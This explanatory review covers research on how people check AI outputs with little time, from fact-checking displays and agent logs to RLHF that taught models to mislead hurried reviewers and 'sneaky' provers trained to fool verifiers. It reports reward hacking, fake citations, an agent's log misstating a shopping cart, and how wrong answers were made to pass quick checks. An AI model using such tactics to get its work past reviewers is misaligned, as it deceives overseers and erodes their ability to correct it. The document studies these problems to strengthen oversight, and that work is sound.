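*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that accompanied forecasts of one household's electricity use. Explanations of this kind had scored highly for plausibility, coherence and clarity. In five experiments with 2,730 judgments, they did not improve accuracy on any task, including estimating how far off a forecast was. But they raised confidence, and a control with uninformative text suggested that the mere presence of text was responsible. When the researchers fed the forecasting model abnormal data, the explanations seemed to make its unreliable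 forecasts harder to spot.

However, the judges in these experiments were language models standing in for people, and the same two models had written the explanations, so the results are weak evidence about human reviewers. They are more relevant to companies that use one model to check another, and they confirm that a high score for writing quality doesn't show that an explanation is useful.

### Telling a checkable explanation from a persuasive one

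When a recommendation is wrong, a checkable explanation contains a flaw that the reviewer can find, such as a route through a wall or a kidney clearance that doesn't match the lab record. A designer can test for this by having the model write explanations for both the right answer and a plausible wrong one. If reviewers can't tell which is which, the explanations probably do little except persuade.

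The reviewer also needs something outside the explanation to check it against. When the screen cites this morning's lab value, for example, the duty doctor can look it up in the patient's record. A model can invent a precise figure, so the citation helps only if the reviewer opens the record, and the explanation should link directly to it.

The evidence she finds there must be relevant to the decision, unlike the praise for the special effects in the film review. The explanation should therefore include the rule that connects the evidence to the advice. It should also give the strongest reason against the advice, if there is one, although she still depends on the system to find that reason.

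Finally, checking has to take much less work than doing the task. The written maze routes were complete and accurate, but checking them did not take much less work than solving the maze.

To test whether an explanation helps doctors check recommendations, a hospital could give two similar groups of doctors the same mix of right and wrong recommendations and show the explanation to only one group. It could then compare how often each group rejects the wrong recommendations and how often it rejects the right ones. If the explanation lowers both rates, it is making doctors accept more recommendations, right or wrong. Asking doctors whether they like the explanation won't reveal this, since people can find vague rationales convincing.

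## Fact-checking and agent logs: evidence in place of a verdict

If explanations can persuade people to accept wrong answers, a designer could leave out the AI's conclusion and show the reviewer only the evidence it found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Their raters judged the accuracy of single sentences from a chatbot's answers, such as one stating that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

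### Checking facts without the AI's verdict

The researchers took 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for its users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority view counted as the right answer. The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker, which splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

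The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while ordinary raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3%. A company would most want a person to review these sentences, so the researchers used them to compare ten conditions. Each condition had its own group of about 72 people, who each rated about one sentence every four minutes.

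The table shows how often raters were correct in seven of the conditions. Where it gives no percentage, it compares the group with raters who had no help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
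| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| All of these and confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposing AI cases | No clear change | No clear change |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right, but it also did the most harm when the AI was wrong, cutting their odds of a correct rating by about half. Seeing quotes without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

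Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may find useful material even when it draws the wrong conclusion from it, so a rater who sees only the quotes can still reach the right answer. Selecting the quotes seems to matter, because raw search results took the longest to go through and did not help. The opposing cases may have failed because they contained twice as much text as any other display, and raters may have ignored them.

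The benefit of quotes is less certain than it appears in the table. Quotes raised overall accuracy on these sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%, but chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one comparison in 40, and the researchers made nine comparisons. When they repeated the experiment with more practised raters, accuracy without help was already 74.1%. Quotes made no significant difference to it, and the full display, with verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. The evidence that verdicts with reasoning mislead people is therefore stronger than the evidence that quotes help them, at least once people have some practice.

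Every form of help, including quotes, also made raters slower. In the maze studies, a larger bonus reduced overreliance, but here a bonus that doubled accurate raters' hourly pay did not.

Jain and colleagues also combined people and AI by keeping the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and using the raters' majority vote otherwise. This was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotes, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the raters who saw quotes included people from earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the two-point gain. In the last round, accuracy was 90.3% without quotes and 90.5% with them.

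### Linking each claim to its source

Showing people evidence can save them time when they would otherwise have to search a whole document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third read an AI explanation.

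The catch rates and false rejection rates in the table follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Correct judgments | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. People who read an explanation accepted nearly every right answer and most of the wrong ones. People who saw paragraphs caught about twice as many errors but rejected more right answers, and they took eight seconds longer.

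The explanations may have been unusually persuasive because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes produced an objection instead. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake, and professional data curators might be harder to persuade.

The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as where a study took place. For answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full article did better than people with an explanation. People with paragraphs fell in between, though they did not do significantly worse than people with the full article. The software chose the paragraphs by matching words in the AI's answer, so a threat that the AI had left out might not appear in them.

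A link can point to a single table cell instead of a whole paragraph. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a language model write basketball reports with numbers taken directly from a table of match statistics. A reader could hover over a number to see its cell. Sixty people checked reports with and without these links, and some of the reports contained a planted error. With links, people took 20% less time on average to decide whether a report contained an error, but they were no more likely to judge correctly.

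The way the researchers planted errors may help explain this. They linked a number to the wrong cell, one with a similar value, so the number in the text still matched the cell. The reader had to notice that the cell was the wrong one, for example because it held another player's points. Similarly, a link to the lab record would take the duty doctor to the kidney clearance faster, but she would still have to notice if the value came from an old sample. Links also leave the surrounding words unchecked, so a report could give the right score but wrongly call it a narrow win.

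People who doubt an AI answer after seeing links to its evidence may not act on that doubt. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers worked with AI answers about scientific papers. They trusted the answers less when the software matched each claim to evidence in the papers than when it gave ordinary citations, but they edited the text about as much. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from using the evidence properly.

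Better wording is unlikely to make up for a lack of evidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether AI-written justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, mostly using language models in place of people. Rephrasing a justification did not help, but adding relevant outside information did. Larger and better-trained models gave more accurate answers, but their justifications were no more useful for spotting errors.

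### Candidate answers and smaller questions

A quote can often settle a single fact, but many tasks are harder to reduce to one piece of evidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu (not the author of the dermatology study), Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks. Their 1,886 questions covered expert knowledge, web research, long documents and signs of deception by an AI. More than 420 people without special expertise answered them, as did GPT-5-mini.

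On the questions used for the final comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of the people. Choosing between the AI's answer and the majority's answer by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%. This 0.4-point gain is far too small for a study of this size to confirm.

The gain is small partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which limits how much any method of choosing between their answers can add. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those questions. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

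Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had answered wrongly. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was right.

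The other method split each question into parts, nine on average. The AI answered the parts on which it had high confidence, passed the rest to a person and combined the results. Accuracy rose by 10 points on web research, 18 on expert exam questions and 25 on questions about long texts. However, the AI passed only 0.5% of the parts about long texts to people, so that gain is weak evidence about human review. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points, though this figure comes from fewer than 20 questions.

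Splitting questions did not help detect deception. If a conversation was about gardening, for example, the AI created smaller questions about the gardening advice. It never asked anyone whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, which was the point of the task. Before splitting up a review, someone therefore has to check that answering the parts would answer the original question.

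*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is a follow-up by an overlapping team on tasks related to AI safety. The team collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. A majority vote of people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so there was more to gain from combining them.

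Help from the AI made people less likely to correct its errors. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. When Gemini split the questions into parts, the equivalent figures were 21.8% and 36.2%. People did better where the AI was right, so their overall accuracy changed by about two points or less. In one set, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with split questions.

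The researchers did not design these comparisons to isolate the effect of the help, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. They tried to prevent overreliance by shuffling the candidate answers and hiding the AI's confidence, but on one dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of those who chose a candidate picked the right one. The split questions also contained many of the AI's conclusions. On another dataset, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues recommend testing displays that show evidence without a verdict, as in the fact-checking study.

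### Reviewing an agent's finished work

An agent that works alone for several minutes leaves far more to check than a factual sentence does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

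In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed the results using its ordinary log. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, the log recorded three items in a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

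The second study compared three ways to summarise finished work. The researchers made the summaries by hand from the agent's log, and participants could still open the full log.

| Summary | What it showed | Judged correctly, wrong results | Judged correctly, right results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | A written account linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
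| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist of what the result had to satisfy, and the choices the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants used each design on different tasks, so some of the differences between designs may reflect how hard the tasks were. When participants accepted a wrong result, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the plan easy to judge, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

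In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the log and screenshots and compared this design with the original display. Participants had about five minutes per result. They judged 37 of 48 results correctly (77.1%) with the new design and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the original.

This small gain of two correct judgments came from right results that people had wrongly rejected with the old display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display.

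Participants caught errors faster with the new design, taking 3 minutes 50 seconds on average instead of 4 minutes 31 seconds. But when they missed one, they were more confident in their wrong answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6).

The checkmarks may have contributed to this false confidence, because any requirement that the agent wrongly logged as complete got a green checkmark. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a modest improvement. Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar than they would be in everyday use.

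Developers who review a coding agent's work can also trust checks that don't show whether the code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault with no obvious symptoms. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that developers sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct. A test is evidence only about the behaviour it covers, so a summary of an agent's work would be more useful if it listed what the tests left out as well as how many passed.

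### What the agent never looked for

Evidence displays are weakest at revealing omissions. In another task from the Microsoft study, participants asked the agent for every tuna appetiser on a recipe website. In most of the failed attempts, the agent did not scroll down to the appetiser section. Links to the recipes it listed would have been accurate but would not have shown that it missed others. One participant in the third study said "I can't really check that" about whether the agent's search was complete.

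*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examined this limit with a tool that answers questions from a database of food research and shows a summary of the evidence before the answer. Six people with experience in food science tried it. One doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric, and opened the source, which described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries.

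The same participant wondered why the tool had found so few foods connected with heart disease. It had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. Nothing on the screen was false, but the participant knew enough to expect more results.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a reviewer can use information that the system retrieved or that she already knows. If the system missed something she doesn't know, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. The study was small and did not measure whether the tool improved accuracy, but this limit follows from how any such display works.

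A display can narrow the gap by describing the search as well as its results. The Microsoft checklist separated requirements that the evidence contradicted from those the agent had found too little information about. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suggest showing dead ends and trying several routes to an answer. Having the search software record what the agent opened would be safer than relying on the agent's own account, since the shopping cart did not match the log.

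Alongside the statement "no current reason for dabigatran in the file", the system could show the duty doctor that it had searched 288 of 300 pages and could not read the other 12, which were scanned images. She could then spend her four minutes on those 12 pages, where she might find the 2019 letter about the clot. If the system had read the letter but failed to recognise it as a reason for the drug, this record would not reveal the mistake.

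## Training against reviewers who have seconds or minutes

Interface design can only arrange what the model has written, and how the model writes depends on its training. Developers train most chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers. If those people judge quickly, a model can learn to write answers that pass a quick look, whether or not they are right. Developers can also train a model to write answers whose errors are easy to find. Researchers have tested both kinds of training with reviewers under strict time limits, but the models they used are now old or small.

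### How approval becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. The original model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. R* is what the developer wants, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_human is the rating that a person with limited time gives. R_train is the reward model's prediction of that rating, and the language model is trained only on R_train. If hurried people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model learns to give that kind of answer a high score.

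A little algebra shows why this matters. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the reviewers' false rejection rate and c their catch rate. The share of answers they approve is

approval = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × (1 − c).

Suppose the model is right half the time, and reviewers reject 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. They therefore approve 60% of its answers overall. The model could raise that to 70% by getting 75% of its answers right. It could also stay at 50% accuracy and write wrong answers that reviewers reject only 40% of the time. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier to learn.

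Reward hacking is when a model scores well on the measured reward while doing worse at what the reward stands for. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. Someone has to open the sources to tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks that way, and the people who collect ratings usually skip that step because it is expensive.

### Three minutes per question, ten per program

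Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF produces this effect in people, not only in a reward model. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 on reading questions and DeepSeek Coder on programming problems.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write test cases and run it. Reviewers earned more for correct judgments. They saw answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, and no reviewer judged the same question twice.

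The researchers used two rewards for reading. A task-specific reward model had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and a general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they used a rule: a program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest test cases and 0 otherwise. In a pilot, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule imitates a hurried reviewer fairly closely. (The people behind the task-specific reward had no time limit.)

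The table shows what changed. The researchers calculated acceptance of wrong answers using only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Wrong judgments overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
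| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved under any of the rewards. With the task-specific reward, the catch rate on reading questions fell from 59% to 35%, and reviewers did worse overall than chance. The catch rate on programs fell by 18.3 percentage points.

Reduced effort by reviewers does not explain the drop. On reading questions, they used their full three minutes both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training, about 9 minutes 20 seconds compared with 9 minutes, and wrote slightly more tests.

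Training removed the signs that reviewers look for in wrong answers. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or quoted something irrelevant. Afterwards it was more consistent, and its invented or selective evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs more often passed the few simple tests that reviewers wrote. Their structure was also more tangled, so reviewers could not follow the logic and had to depend on those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58%, but the reviewer's own tests found errors only in the earlier model's program.

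As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with rewards for correctness, using the answer key and the full set of tests. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled people far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Detecting the problem inside the model would reduce the burden on the reviewer. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it (an AUC of 0.993). *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats a result like this as a failure to carry over from one task to another, so the model may still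 contain a usable signal.

### What the reward model could not see

Later work has weakened the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they could reward it only for sounding right. The model being trained saw only the opening of each passage, which lacked the information needed to answer in 86 to 88% of cases, by an estimate that relied on GPT-4o.

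A model in that position can't learn to be right, so the main thing it can still learn is to persuade. It also got no credit for answering that it couldn't tell, which a different reward could have encouraged. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as Wen and colleagues had found. The model also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

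They then gave the full passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they used the new model and instructions with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

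Wen's team told the critics that it had withheld the passage from the reward model by design, because hurried people can't read everything either. This is partly fair, since the passages average about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and the reviewers had three. But a reviewer can search the passage for a quoted sentence and find that it isn't there, while a reward model without the passage can't penalise a quotation for being invented. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but the paper describes the training as a standard RLHF set-up.

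The correction is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three rewards and did not repeat the tests with people. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, and only tests with human reviewers could show whether it had.

The programming result seems to be the stronger evidence because its reward was based on real but insufficient evidence about the program, like the judgment of a reviewer who runs two quick tests and approves. However, Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off. A tight limit on program length may also have led the model to write dense, hard-to-read code. They did not rerun the programming experiment, so nobody knows how much of the 18-point drop would remain without these flaws.

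### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train for the opposite result in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They wanted to improve legibility, which is how well a reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones by reading them. Their method is based on a game that Anil and others proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right.

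Two properties from the theory of proof systems define success. Here x is a problem, h(x) is a helpful prover's solution, and v is the verifier's verdict, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept).

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem, and the verifier accepts every solution. For all x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it. For every prover s of the same kind and all x, if s(x) is wrong, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

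For a human reviewer, soundness would mean a catch rate of 100%, even against the most misleading answers such a model can write. Completeness would mean that the model is never wrong and the reviewer's false rejection rate is zero. Neither people nor neural networks meet these standards, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for training that gets closer to both.

### One round of prover-verifier training

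The problems are grade-school word problems with known answers. The researchers split the set in half so that the prover and the verifier never train on the same problems.

Each round starts by training the verifier to score right solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem. The solutions come from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.

The researchers then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover. For each problem, an instruction randomly tells the prover to be either helpful or "sneaky". The helpful role earns reward for solutions that are right and convincing, and the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Let k be +1 if the solution is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let r be +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky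 role. The reward is

R = k × r × V′ if V′ is above zero, and R = −1 otherwise.

If V′ is 0.6, for instance, the helpful prover gets a reward of 0.6 for a right solution and −0.6 for a wrong one. These rewards are reversed for the sneaky prover. A solution that scores no better than average gets −1 even if it is correct, so the helpful prover can get a lower reward for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a convincing mistake. A version of the reward that put correctness first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that, with that version, the two roles quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier recognise the style without learning to find errors.

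The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Both models then restart from their original state. The only change is that the verifier's training material now includes the latest sneaky solutions. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

Its mistakes also became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost. A gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution is orderly and almost entirely correct, but it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The flatmates therefore buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of the correct $75.

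Unlike RLHF, this training uses an answer key to reward correctness, and its checker keeps learning from the tricks that most recently fooled it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes such games as optimising for legible reasoning rather than a true conclusion. That concern is fair for any task without an answer key, since nothing else in the game establishes which conclusion is true. Kirchner and colleagues also expect the method to fail where people can't put their reasons into words, as when they recognise a face.

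### What people could judge in 45 seconds

The researchers hired 75 contractors to test whether people can also check solutions that suit a small verifier. Contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training and worked for at most four hours. After excluding four people who did no better than guessing, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

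The comparison model, trained only to get the final answer right, became highly accurate and hard to read. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People judged them less accurately and more slowly than the original model's solutions. The decline was steepest on questions the model could not reliably solve, where reviewers have the most errors to catch.

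This fits the control experiment by Wen and colleagues. When they trained their reading model only on correctness, reviewers found its explanations unconvincing, and many answered that they were unsure. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't train the model to mislead readers or to help them.

Over the rounds of prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and in less time. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the original model and people could judge its solutions about as well, so the training preserved the original model's legibility but did not improve on it. The main measure was people's overall accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong solutions. That can improve because people catch more errors or because they reject fewer right solutions, and a hospital would want to know which.

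The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that these became harder to judge in later rounds, both for people and for the small verifier. But the result for people comes from a pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit, and they warn that the pilot was potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend.

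The main study left out sneaky solutions, so it shows only that people can check the work of a model trained to be helpful, including its honest mistakes. Soundness requires that people can also resist a model that tries to fool them. If the pilot is right, each round of training also produces a model that is better at deceiving people in a hurry. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using that model to train other models to find errors.

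### The accuracy cost of legibility

The legible prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only on correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the loss at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the legible model and 80% for the other.

The legible model makes twice as many errors as the less legible one, 40 per 100 problems instead of 20. Fewer of its errors will get through only if reviewers miss them less than half as often. If reviewers catch 40% of the less legible model's errors, 12 get through. To match that, they would have to catch 70% of the legible model's errors, and they would then have 28 rejected answers to redo instead of 8. Legibility is worth more where an undetected error does great harm and a rejected answer takes only a few minutes to redo.

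The loss of accuracy from training for legibility may be partly avoidable. The prover reasoned and explained its answer in the same text, so pressure to write simply may have made it reason less well. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to explain it.

Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026 by training a solver purely for correctness and then freezing it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer, and is given the correct one so that it can avoid it. Kim and Lee also redefined completeness so that the verifier must accept the prover's correct solutions, but the prover doesn't have to solve every problem. This separates how often a model is right from how well others can check it.

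| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with ordinary prover-verifier training probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its score. They used Llama 2 and an even smaller verifier, both old models by 2026.

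Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, and report only that these became shorter and more structured. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator has to write up those answers too. If it writes them up as neatly as the right ones, they could mislead readers in the same way that persuasive explanations led medical students to accept wrong diagnoses. Kim and Lee's reward penalises translations that make a wrong answer look convincing to the verifier. The most important missing result is whether a person can then see the flaw in 45 seconds.

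### When the checker makes mistakes

The theory behind these games assumes a verifier that carries out every check correctly, but a tired person does not. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (September 2026) work out what completeness and soundness mean when the verifier is a person who makes mistakes. They study how a person should question a trained model before accepting its claim, and do not train a model themselves.

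In their main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. She then draws one at random and compares it with the records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, the draw finds a broken one with a probability of at least 1/J. If she carries out a check correctly with probability c, the chance that a faulty schedule passes n checks is at most

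(1 − c/J)ⁿ.

A sound schedule is sure to pass only if she makes no mistake on any check. So if the AI always supplies the right records, she accepts a sound schedule with probability at least cⁿ. Each extra check makes her less likely to accept a faulty schedule, but it also adds another point where a mistake could lead her to reject a sound one.

Spot checks are a poor way to find a single conflict in a long list, however careful the reviewer is. If a schedule has 100 requirements and she gets 90% of her checks right, the schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting a faulty one down to 5%. The guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is then practically zero. Even if she made only one mistake in a thousand checks, she would need 299 checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule would be about 74%.

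Quick checks work much better when each one has a good chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Redoing the whole multiplication correctly would expose any mistake, but they assume that a person does this only 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product. Five quick randomised tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time, reduce that risk to 3.3% and still accept a right product at least 91% of the time. This advantage depends on their assumptions about mental effort. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would do about as well as the five tests.

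These calculations require a known chance that a check will expose a wrong recommendation. The duty doctor doesn't know that chance when she looks up the kidney clearance, because nobody has a complete list of the ways the advice could be wrong. A hospital could at least list the requirements for a narrow type of recommendation, such as stopping a drug because of poor kidney function, but it would then have to measure how reliably doctors carry out each check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this has not been tested.

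### Is a small verifier a fair stand-in for a hurried person?

The main evidence that a small verifier can stand in for human reviewers with little time is that the helpful prover's solutions became easier for human contractors to judge as it trained against the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the benefit carried over to people at all. But similar trends in average performance do not show that the verifier and the contractors miss the same errors. A direct test would give both the same wrong solutions and compare which ones each accepts.

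A small verifier model and a person with 45 seconds are likely to check a solution differently. The model reads every line but may not follow the argument, while the person may follow the argument but never reach the line with the error. Putting the decisive step first would help the person but might not raise the verifier's score for the solution. The verifier is also trained on the latest misleading solutions, with the correct answers provided. The contractors, by contrast, never learned whether their judgments were correct, and most reviewers at work don't either.

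The size of the verifier matters too. Training went well when the computing power used to train the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of that used to train the prover. At a ten-thousandth, the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the two were equally large, its output became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed these runs. No one has worked out what size of model corresponds to a contractor with 45 seconds or a doctor with four minutes.

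A verifier that works on one task may be useless on a harder one. Zhang and colleagues simulated one model questioning another about its answer and then accepting or rejecting that answer. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the first answer unchanged.

| Exam | Answering model and questioner | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% |
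| Humanity's Last Exam (harder) | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% |

On the harder exam, the small Haiku model accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Training a prover to convince it on that exam would do little to teach the prover to answer correctly. The results are better evidence of the limits of a weak checker than of the limits of Kirchner's method, because these verifiers were not trained against a sneaky prover.

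A checker that closely imitates a hurried person can also be the wrong thing to train against. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the two-test rule agreed with reviewers' verdicts almost as well as the reviewers agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). Training on that rule alone produced faulty programs that reviewers accepted, because the rule missed the same errors they did. Kirchner and colleagues also used a weak checker, but they combined it with an answer key and kept retraining it on the errors it had missed.

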